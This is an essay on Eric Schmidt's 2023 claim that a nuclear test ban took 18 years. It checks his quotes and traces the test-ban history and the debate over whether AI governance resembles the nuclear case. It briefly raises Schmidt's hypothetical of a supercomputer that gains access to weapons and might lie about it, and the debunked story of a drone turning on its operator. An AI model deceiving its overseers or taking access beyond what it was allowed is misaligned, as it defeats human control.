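# Eric Schmidt on AI and the 18 years it took to reach a nuclear test ban

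## What Schmidt said in November 2023 and what he proposed

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive who was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. In an interview in Washington on 28 November 2023, he compared artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons. He said it had taken 18 years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to reach a treaty on test bans, and that there was less time with AI. A test ban is an agreement among states to give up some or all nuclear test explosions. Schmidt evidently meant the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, since the bombings took place in 1945.

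Since 2011 he has worked in both the technology industry and the US defence establishment. He was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, from 2015 to 2018 and a technical adviser until 2020, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. He also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the White House. In 2021 he launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to keep the United States ahead in AI and related technologies. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. A second book with Kissinger, *Genesis*, came out in November 2024, according to Bonette's *Eric Schmidt ’76, Former Google CEO, Talks About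 the Future of AI* (2024).

Schmidt also invests in AI. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a written statement to the Senate from December 2023, he said he was an investor in many of the companies building smaller AI models. In March 2025 he and two co-authors warned against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligent AI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. Gizmodo pointed out that his company White Stork was building autonomous drone technology at the time. His nonprofit also hosts a yearly AI exposition in Washington where Lockheed Martin stages demonstrations (Fortune, 2025). Schmidt therefore stands to gain from fast American AI development and from military buying, though it is less obvious that he gains from telling people that time is short.

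### The words and their source

Mike Allen of the news site Axios interviewed Schmidt at the site's AI+ Summit, and Axios (2023) printed the remark in its newsletter the next morning. "After Nagasaki and Hiroshima, it took 18 years to get to a treaty," Schmidt said, "over test bans and things like that." He went on, "We don't have that kind of time today."

This is the version that circulates, but MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, published a fuller account of the interview. It quotes Schmidt as speaking of "treaties that took 18 years or so" to get to a test ban, and then saying "We don't have that kind of time", without "today". Either one of the outlets tidied his speech or he made the point twice. MeriTalk's wording is rougher and probably closer to what he said. Axios streamed the summit online, but no full transcript seems to be public, so the famous sentence is best treated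 as a press excerpt.

The context of the sentence matters more than the "or so", and only MeriTalk gives it. Someone had asked Schmidt whether regulation at a global level was feasible. He answered that senior engineers in the industry wanted regulation and accepted that the technology was moving past what governments understood. He said all the big AI companies had teams working on guardrails, the safety measures they add to their products, but "none of us believe that this is strong enough". He then made the remark about the 18 years and concluded from the lack of time that "the best path is to build some IPCC-like environment globally", meaning a body that, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), would give policymakers accurate information. In context, the remark was an argument for starting with something quicker and weaker than a treaty. Axios's short version puts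 the nuclear comparison and the expert body in separate items, so readers could easily mistake the remark for a call for a quick treaty.

Schmidt had made a similar point before, without the number. In late 2021, when he and Kissinger gave the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, he credited the nuclear doctrines of the 1950s with keeping the world safe but regretted that they were worked out "after a tragedy, as opposed to before a tragedy". He wanted the conversation about AI to happen before one. He may have used the 18-year line only once. It does not appear in the Harvard Gazette's report of a talk he gave at Harvard on 11 October 2023, or in the student newspaper's report of the same evening, *Former CEO and Chairman of Google Eric Schmidt Talks AI* (Martinez, 2023). It is also not in his statement for the Senate forum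 on AI and national security, which *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) dates to 6 December, eight days after the Axios interview.

### Three estimates of the time left

In the interview, Schmidt said the danger begins at "the point at which the computer can start to make its own decisions". His example was a supercomputer under guard that one day discovers it has access to weapons, when nobody could be sure it would tell the truth about it. He suggested that perhaps one should build a system that tells the truth before allowing it near weapons. He called all this theoretical, said "we're going to be fine for some years", and expected the coming year to bring more ordinary problems with copyright, misinformation and elections. He also thought an AI doctor for people who have none and an AI tutor for every student were obvious products to build, and he challenged the audience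 to call them a net negative.

Three numbers came out of this, and later accounts conflated them. Axios wrote that AI capabilities "could endanger humanity within five to 10 years". It also reported that some experts expected computers to make independent decisions in two to four years, and that two years earlier the expectation had been 20 years. MeriTalk's account shows that all three numbers were estimates of when computers would be able to set their own "objective function", the measure of success that a system works to maximise. At present people choose it. "Five to ten" was Schmidt's own estimate. The phrase about endangering humanity was Axios's paraphrase, though a fair one, since Schmidt had just said that this is when things stop being fine.

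Schmidt's figure of 20 years sounds more like a habit of speech than a forecast, since he said the answer "had always been" 20 years. It was also not his own estimate. In the 2021 lecture he gave his personal opinion as "fifteen years or so" for what sounds like the same threshold.

| Estimate | Whose | Made in | Years it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | The customary answer, according to Schmidt | 2021 | About 2041 |
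| "Fifteen years or so" | Schmidt | Late 2021 | About 2036 |
| Five to ten years | Schmidt | November 2023 | 2028 to 2033 |
| Two to four years | Some others, according to Schmidt | November 2023 | 2025 to 2027 |

Schmidt's own date moved between three and eight years earlier in the space of two years, a large revision that came after ChatGPT. Comparing the customary 20 years with the shortest new estimate, "two to four", overstates the change by making it look like about 15 years.

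### What happened to the remark in repetition

The Hill's *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years* (2023) gave only the lower figure in its headline, though its first sentence said "five to 10 years". It also combined the three numbers into a single series of forecasts, reporting that experts used to warn that AI could endanger humanity in 20 years and now thought it could in two to four. It changed a system that "discovers access to weapons" into one that might go about "discovering weapons", which is a different worry. It also said Schmidt left Google in 2011, when he had only stepped down as chief executive.

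The technology site Futurism did much the same. Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years* gave the full range in the text below the title. It also described Schmidt as "now the chairman" of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which no longer existed. This error lends a private citizen's opinion some official weight. The commission was due to dissolve on 1 October 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October*, and the University of North Texas captured its website for an archive four days later. The Aspen Security Forum's *A New Frontier* (2022) had also called him chairman, nine months after the closure.

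Al-Sibai also made a mistake about Schmidt's proposed remedy. She wrote that he wanted a "non-governmental" organisation akin to the IPCC, but the IPCC is intergovernmental and works for governments. Her description has some truth to it, though, because Schmidt wanted scientists to run the new body and diplomats to be kept out.

### An expert panel and a rule against surprises

He had proposed that body six weeks before the interview, in a *Financial Times* article with the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, reproduced in Suleyman (2023), *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is and how fast it develops, and needed one before anyone rushed into "over-regulation". Their International Panel on AI Safety would collect what is known about existing models, their abilities and risks, and where they might be in three years. It would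 not do its own research or propose policy. Companies would report to it voluntarily at first, and where they withheld access, it would use public information.

A fuller outline, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), followed on 27 October. Its seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It called for experts from around the world, stable and independent funding, and protection for companies' intellectual property. The panel should "avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority" and would start as a purely fact-finding exercise. MeriTalk reports that at the Axios summit Schmidt also supported a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear technology for diversion to weapons. Such a body would be far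 stronger than the proposed panel, but MeriTalk quotes him only on the IPCC.

His second remedy was older and came from nuclear diplomacy. On 22 July 2022, at the Aspen Security Forum, he said that "in the 50s and 60s" the powers had worked out a "no surprise" rule about nuclear tests and that a ban on them eventually followed. Vice's *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is as Powerful as Nukes* quoted the passage and scoffed at it, partly because the treaties he admired had come only after the destruction of two cities and decades of nuclear explosions. Schmidt feared that the United States and China would each mistake the other's preparations for a threat and start arming in response. In AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach*, he gave the example of missile tests, where a state will "notify everyone" before a launch. He asked "Who do we call?" about AI, since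 he saw nobody on either side to negotiate with.

Schmidt returned to the idea two months after the Axios interview, at a forum of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington. NTI gives the date as 24 January without a year, but it must have been 2024, because the account by its nuclear policy director, Patricia Jaworek, mentions President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Schmidt suggested beginning with a "no-surprise" treaty and said, "If you're going to test something, don't do it in secret". A rival might detect the secret test and react to it.

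His dates are wrong for missile launches. *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction* (Maitre, 2023) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union first addressed launch notification in 1971, in an agreement that covered only launches going beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other. The SALT II treaty of 1979 included a broader duty to give notice, but it never took effect because the treaty was not ratified. The two governments did not agree to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile until 31 May 1988, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Each then had to give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and area of impact. Something like "notify everyone" came only with the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a political commitment that 143 states had subscribed to by May 2023.

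The claim doesn't hold for notice of nuclear explosions either. Atomic Archive's *Arms Control Treaties*, a dated list, includes no agreement on giving notice of tests that predates the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Schmidt may have been thinking of some informal practice, but the formal agreements came in the opposite order from his, with the ban in 1963, partial notice of launches in 1971 and full notice in 1988, 43 years after Hiroshima.

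This delay is awkward for a proposal whose appeal is that it could come first, but it doesn't prove that such a rule is hard to write. The United States proposed the separate 1988 agreement in May, and the two sides signed it by the end of the month because they had already drafted the language in longer arms talks. China has also accepted a rule of this kind, in a launch-notification agreement with Russia from 2010, renewed in 2020. The weak point may be getting a notification to the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators reportedly took a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile, and aides readied President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch, but Maitre notes that the Russian foreign ministry had failed to pass the message on. The question "Who do we call?" was therefore more apt than Schmidt's historical precedent.

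### Against a pause, for regulation of some kind

Earlier in 2023 Schmidt had sounded less hurried about rules. In late March a group including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", in an interview summarised in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023). He thought people might be understating the risks, and he wanted everybody to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. But he expected a government response to be "clumsy" and favoured "letting the industry try to get its act together".

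In May he went further on NBC's *Meet the Press*, where he argued that nobody outside the industry could know enough to set the boundaries, according to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023). He objected to "premature regulation" and preferred an agreement among the key companies not to race to the bottom.

The November remark can be reconciled with his other statements that year. At the Axios summit, Schmidt did not ask for a pause or for a treaty that would limit development. A panel that only gathers facts would not set the United States back in a race with China, and it would address his complaint since April that officials do not understand the technology. On this reading, he wanted urgent talks and better-informed governments all year, while development continued. His Senate statement even allowed for stopping at certain thresholds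 of capability, where "we should stop and consider". That is compatible with opposing a pause that starts on a fixed date regardless of what the models can do.

The other reading starts from Schmidt's diagnosis that 18 years is too long to wait. One would expect someone who believed that to be interested in gaining time, but he had rejected the one current proposal that aimed to do so. In the spring he trusted companies to restrain themselves; by November he was saying that nobody in the industry thought their guardrails were strong enough. According to the Harvard Gazette's summary of his October talk, he said governments needed to lead on regulation, which is hard to reconcile with what he told NBC in May. In his Senate statement, he urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster and asked for $32 billion for non-defence AI research. Eight days earlier, his example of catastrophe had been a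 computer that finds its way to weapons. He did call for meaningful human control over robotic warfare, which reduces the conflict between these positions, but he didn't say who would decide that a threshold had been crossed or how China could be made to stop at it too.

The first reading seems to fit his proposals better, since neither the panel nor the no-surprise treaty would have slowed anyone down. But he did change his mind between May and the autumn about who should write the rules. The panel is also a modest answer to the danger he described, because it could have told governments that a machine was about to choose its own goals but would have had no power to act.

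## Did a nuclear test ban take 18 years?

Schmidt's figure is right almost to the day. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom on 5 August 1963. That was one day short of the bombing's 18th anniversary, as the JFK Library points out. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. States may still test underground as long as no radioactive debris ends up outside their territory, according to the US National Archives.

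But the 18 years are counted from the first use of the weapon, and for almost half of that time no government had publicly proposed a test ban. Other starting points give a much shorter time, and a different definition of a test ban can make it much longer.

| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 18 years less a day |
| Indian prime minister Nehru's call for a "standstill", April 1954 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 9 years 4 months |
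| Soviet proposal, 10 May 1955 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 8 years 3 months |
| Opening of the Geneva talks, 31 October 1958 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 4 years 9 months |
| Opening of the Moscow talks, 15 July 1963 | Agreed text, 25 July 1963 | 10 days |
| Hiroshima | Antarctic Treaty, 1 December 1959 | 14 years 4 months |
| Hiroshima | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opens for signature, 24 September 1996 | 51 years |
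| Hiroshima | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in force | Not yet, after 81 years |

Hiroshima is a fair starting point for measuring how long a dangerous technology went without any binding limit on testing. October 1958 is a better one for measuring how long rival states need to reach an agreement once they start negotiating. The ten days of talks in Moscow are a poor measure of either, because they followed almost five years of rejected drafts.

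The first ban on nuclear explosions anywhere came about 14 years after Hiroshima, with the Antarctic Treaty. It banned nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and "peaceful" nuclear explosions across the continent and allowed inspections anywhere and at any time, as Musto (2019) recounts in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*. The Soviet Union signed it while refusing anything similar at home. There was little to hide in Antarctica, and the Eisenhower administration liked that a deal there seemed unlikely to affect the wider disarmament talks. Some diplomats and journalists later credited the treaty with creating the confidence that made the 1963 agreement possible, but that is hard to test.

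### Nine years without a proposal

Governments tried to control nuclear technology soon after the war, but they sought much more than a test ban. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all atomic research and the materials and equipment for producing atomic energy. The Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. It demanded that the United States stop making weapons and hand over technical information. Neither side compromised, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

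At least one insider proposed a test ban early. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had been instrumental in the wartime bomb project, urged the US government to seek an agreement with Moscow before testing its first hydrogen bomb. He failed, and the test went ahead that year.

Fallout changed the politics of nuclear testing. On 1 March 1954, local time, the United States set off the Castle Bravo device in the Pacific. The testers had expected a yield of eight megatons, but it was 15, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life, according to a military analysis from that May cited in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of 65 declassified American documents. The fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died.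 Nehru made his appeal within weeks of the test.

President Eisenhower saw the appeal of a pause in testing. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, wanted to continue, and he was reluctant to overrule it.

The Soviet proposal of May 1955 didn't start a real negotiation either. It was part of a general disarmament plan that would have closed all foreign military bases, which the United States could not accept while it was defending Western Europe. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, a reissue of an essay by Kimball and Boese (2003), describes the offers of those years as mostly propaganda. When Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957, he made it conditional on international inspections and an end to the production of bomb material, and the Soviet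 government predictably refused. The JFK Library's "more than eight years" of negotiations therefore include about three in which nobody negotiated seriously.

### The plan for 170 control posts

Progress toward a test ban sped up in 1958. The Soviet Union announced on 31 March that it would stop testing, and that summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be policed. They considered four ways of detecting a distant explosion: sampling the air for debris, listening for the sound wave, recording the tremor in the ground and picking up the electromagnetic signal. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

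The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. The moratorium began in November, just over seven months after the Soviet announcement. A pause without a treaty therefore came quickly, although all three governments hurried through more tests in September and October. Together they conducted 116 tests that year, up from 55 the year before.

The experts had left vague who would staff the control posts and who would decide when to send a team to inspect a suspicious site. Inspections mattered because a small underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so the staff at a control post could record a tremor without being able to tell what had caused it.

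In January 1959 the American side announced that new data from its underground tests suggested many more earthquakes would look like explosions than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion. Burr and Montford show that the Soviet objections were right, because the US Air Force office behind the estimate had greatly exaggerated the number of small earthquakes on Soviet territory. The office's work was so secret that years passed before anyone found the error. By then Eisenhower's science adviser had told him that certainty about the smallest tests would require inspecting about 1,715 tremors a year.

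American scientists had also thought of a way to cheat. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, calculated that a bomb set off in a very large underground cavity would send out a much weaker tremor, an effect known as decoupling. In theory, a 100-kiloton explosion could look like one of half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, the volume of a cube 100 metres on each side. Several of Eisenhower's advisers doubted that anyone would dig it, but in July 1959 he concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

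### The quarrel over inspections

Because instruments could not determine what had caused a tremor, the talks came to focus on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit Soviet territory. In 1959, American officials had discussed a quota of 100 visits. When they later made a formal offer, they asked to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, or about 20 a year.

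| Date | US and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 a year | None, from November |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| 15 July 1963 | Inspections, with no number pressed | None |

The gap was narrower in private than the table suggests. In January 1963 Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five visits, which would have left the two sides two or three visits apart. There may also have been a misunderstanding. Khrushchev said he had come back to the idea of inspections because an American diplomat, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough. Dean denied saying this, and his interpreter backed him up.

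The failure to reach a comprehensive ban was about more than two or three visits. The negotiators had not agreed on how an inspection would work either, and Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough. Secrecy was the deeper problem. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed country, and the Soviet side suspected something close to this. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had been exaggerating the size of his missile force for years, and even an honest inspection would have risked exposing this.

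### A spy plane and the end of the moratorium

The two sides had come fairly close to a deal in the spring of 1960. They had agreed on the outline of a ban on all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend while scientists studied how to detect them. They left the length of that suspension and the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

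The U-2 incident was probably not the only reason a test ban took three more years. When the Soviet side proposed a number of annual on-site inspections that July, it offered three, while the West wanted 20, so the leaders would have had a large difference to settle in Paris. The incident did end a promising moment in the talks, and it confirmed Khrushchev's suspicion that the Americans wanted inspections so they could spy on his country.

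The moratorium lasted more than a year after the summit. France, which had not joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and weapons designers and generals in both Washington and Moscow pressed to resume testing. Khrushchev gave way first, and on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere after one day's notice. A panel of scientists had advised Kennedy that summer that there was no urgent technical need to test, but he ordered underground tests within days, when he learned of the third Soviet explosion. "They had spit in our eye three times," he told his ambassador to the UN. The first American test followed on 15 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded.

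American opponents of a ban tended to argue both that the Soviet Union would cheat and that the United States had to test to stay ahead. The physicist Edward Teller, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, pressed the argument about cheating hard. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later recalled that the military had suggested the Soviets might test behind the moon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, told the administration in April 1963 that superiority required testing "in all environments". Their testimony could have defeated a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

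McNamara thought the opposite. The United States was ahead in most kinds of weapons, so a ban on all tests would tend to preserve its lead, and he considered the risk of some Soviet cheating smaller than the risk of everyone being free to test.

### Ten days in Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought both governments close to nuclear war and left both leaders wanting an agreement. But the talks of January 1963 still failed over inspections, as all the earlier ones had, and in March Khrushchev said he would not add a single visit to his offer. The leaders then exchanged a series of secret letters. In a speech at American University on 10 June, Kennedy called for an end to the Cold War and promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

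On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests. Tests in the air, in space and under water could be detected from a distance, so the dispute over inspectors no longer mattered. When the American and British envoys reached Moscow on 15 July, they raised a comprehensive ban once more, without success. A member of the US delegation recalled that they tried to telephone the Soviet geophysicists they knew, who would have worked on underground tests, and none answered. The text was ready ten days after the envoys arrived, and the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

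Little in the final treaty was new. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered one in September 1961. In August 1962 the American and British governments proposed a draft covering the same three environments as the final treaty. The Soviet Union rejected all three offers, insisting on a ban on all tests. It had made a similar offer in November 1961, with an open-ended halt to underground tests and no inspections, but the West rejected it.

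A narrower version of the 1963 treaty was therefore available less than 14 years after Hiroshima. One can see the later delay as a waste, or as the result of trying for a better treaty. Macmillan reasonably argued in 1959 that permitting any tests would give new nuclear powers a loophole. By 1963 the alternative to the limited treaty was probably no treaty. Khrushchev also had a new reason to sign. He was quarrelling with China, and a test ban would isolate its government, which was about to test its own bomb.

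### What the delay cost

According to the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, states had carried out 550 nuclear tests by the end of 1962. Of these, 496, or 90 percent, took place in or after 1954, the year Nehru asked for a standstill. France carried out six of those 496, and the three future signatories carried out the rest. Almost half of the 550 took place in 1961 and 1962, after the moratorium broke down, including a record 178 in 1962.

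A treaty on the 1963 model would not have prevented all of these tests, because some were underground, but it would have prevented a great deal of fallout. According to Burr and Montford, a US government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Of the 2,056 nuclear tests in the tally, 50 took place in 1963, the year of the treaty, and 1,456, or 71 percent, came later. The ten years after 1963 had more tests than the ten years before it, 626 compared with 514. Anyone who says it took 18 years to get a test ban should add that most nuclear testing happened after the ban.

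### Cleaner air and more tests

The treaty did what the public had most wanted. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again, and fallout dropped sharply. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but they accounted for only about 70 of the 528 atmospheric tests on record.

The treaty did not slow weapons development in the countries that signed it. Kennedy had won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising vigorous underground testing and more money for the laboratories. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also weakened the movement for a full ban, because it moved testing underground, where people could no longer see it and had less reason to fear fallout in their milk. If they are right, the quick, partial agreement made a full ban harder to get.

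Kennedy had hoped to keep other countries, especially China, from getting the bomb. China tested on 16 October 1964, little more than a year after the treaty took effect. His fear of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s did not come true, but the treaty contributed only modestly to that. His own arms control agency had predicted that a test ban would not much hinder countries seeking the bomb, though it might make other measures easier.

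### The full ban, still not in force

A ban on all tests had to wait for the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union stopped testing after 1990 and the United States after 1992, and negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. By 24 September 2026, its 30th anniversary, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified, and nine are missing: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia had ratified but withdrew in 2023. (The Council's list also includes Indonesia, which ratified in 2012.)

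States have mostly behaved as if the treaty were binding. Since it opened for signature, the tally records ten tests, four by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea, the last in September 2017. But in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though the United States had not tested by the anniversary. Russia also threatened to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

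The argument is still about small underground explosions. In 2026 the US government accused China of conducting a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The monitoring data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and nobody can demand an inspection of the site because the treaty provides for inspections only once it is in force. American researchers have also been studying the muffling method Latter described in 1959. They set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled nuclear test would look like from a distance, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

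## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons as a problem for governments

The test ban took 18 years largely because governments were slow to propose one and then could not agree on inspections. Schmidt's figure is a guide to AI only if governments face similar obstacles in controlling AI, which they could even if the technology itself does not resemble a bomb.

### What others borrowed from the nuclear case in 2023

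By November 2023 the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons was already common. That spring Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people in every field of thought. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts that Altman also cited the IAEA's founding as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea of a similar agency for AI.

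The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, borrowed much less from the nuclear comparison. Its statement of May 2023, which leading AI scientists signed, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It mentioned nuclear war to show how seriously to take AI and proposed no institution. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, described the signatories as claiming that AI is as great a threat as nuclear war, which is a stronger claim than the statement made.

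Schmidt compared AI to nuclear weapons only in how long governments took to act, so one can reject an IAEA for AI as unworkable and still agree with him that states are slow. But the length of the delay depends on which nuclear precedent one picks. The IAEA, Altman's example, opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima and six years before the test ban.

In an essay for the think tank CIRSD, Backovsky and Bryson listed Altman and the AI commentators Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among those who wanted a body like the IAEA. Unexpectedly, those who warned against copying nuclear governance too closely included Ian Stewart, Matt Korda and Divyansh Kaushik, whom the essay counts as nuclear experts.

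### Forty-three attempts to learn from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or proposed only extending existing law to AI weapons.

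She sorted the works by the problem they address. Some deal with the early years of a powerful technology, before anyone has settled how to govern it. Toby Ord, for example, used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that nobody should delay AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will hold rivals back. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international body.

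Another group of works covers security and strategy. Most of them avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, since AI is not a weapon system. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues instead built a model that combines an arms race with a race for patents. In their model, spending on safety can raise the overall danger, because developers respond by deploying immature systems sooner.

Works on international institutions and agreements repeatedly discuss the IAEA, though most also stress that it would fit AI badly. The remaining works examine domestic safety rules, such as those requiring nuclear power station operators to show that risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz finds these authors fairly optimistic, perhaps because a government can regulate its own companies without a rival government's agreement.

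Her central finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that any AI plan which locks in one country's advantage will look unfair to its rivals. The bold proposals of the 1940s also make equally bold ones for AI easier to discuss. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

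This is a fair answer to critics who merely list differences, but Hatz's sample favors it, because people who thought the nuclear case had nothing to offer were unlikely to write a study she would include. Her argument also applies to only some uses of Schmidt's remark. The remark can serve as a warning against counting on a quick treaty even if the two cases have little in common. Using it to forecast that an AI treaty would take about 18 years requires them to be very similar, and the forecast would rest on a single case in which several things went wrong that might not go wrong again.

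### Objections to the comparison

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the clearest account of why it matters that AI is a general-purpose technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this separation. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Kaushik and another critic, Rumtin Sepasspour, have raised the same objection.

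Governments don't have to treat all AI alike. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests a nuclear-style structure only for AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. For AI with minimal risks, he points to the way the internet is governed. The 1963 test ban treaty was also selective, since it did not restrict reactors or even the bombs themselves. This approach works as long as the dangerous systems are also the expensive ones, but Klyman and Piliero point out that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download.

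Klyman and Piliero also stress that companies build AI. In 2023 firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. Three governments could start the moratorium of 1958 because they owned the bombs and the test sites. Stewart and Sepasspour make the same objection, but it is weakened by the fact that companies have to obey the law of the country they work in. Klyman and Piliero cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and they say the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. An agreement between a few governments could therefore cover many developers. Enforcing it at home would be harder, and they mention that Nvidia has repeatedly worked around US export controls on chips.

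The dispute over AI's risks is a more serious obstacle. Stewart (2023) wrote in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only once they agree on what the threat is. Boudreaux and colleagues also count disagreement about the risks among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Kaushik and Korda described in *Panic about overhyped AI risk* how easily a false alarm can spread. News stories had reported that a drone turned on its operator in an Air Force simulation, but there had been no simulation, and the officer who told the story later called it a thought experiment.

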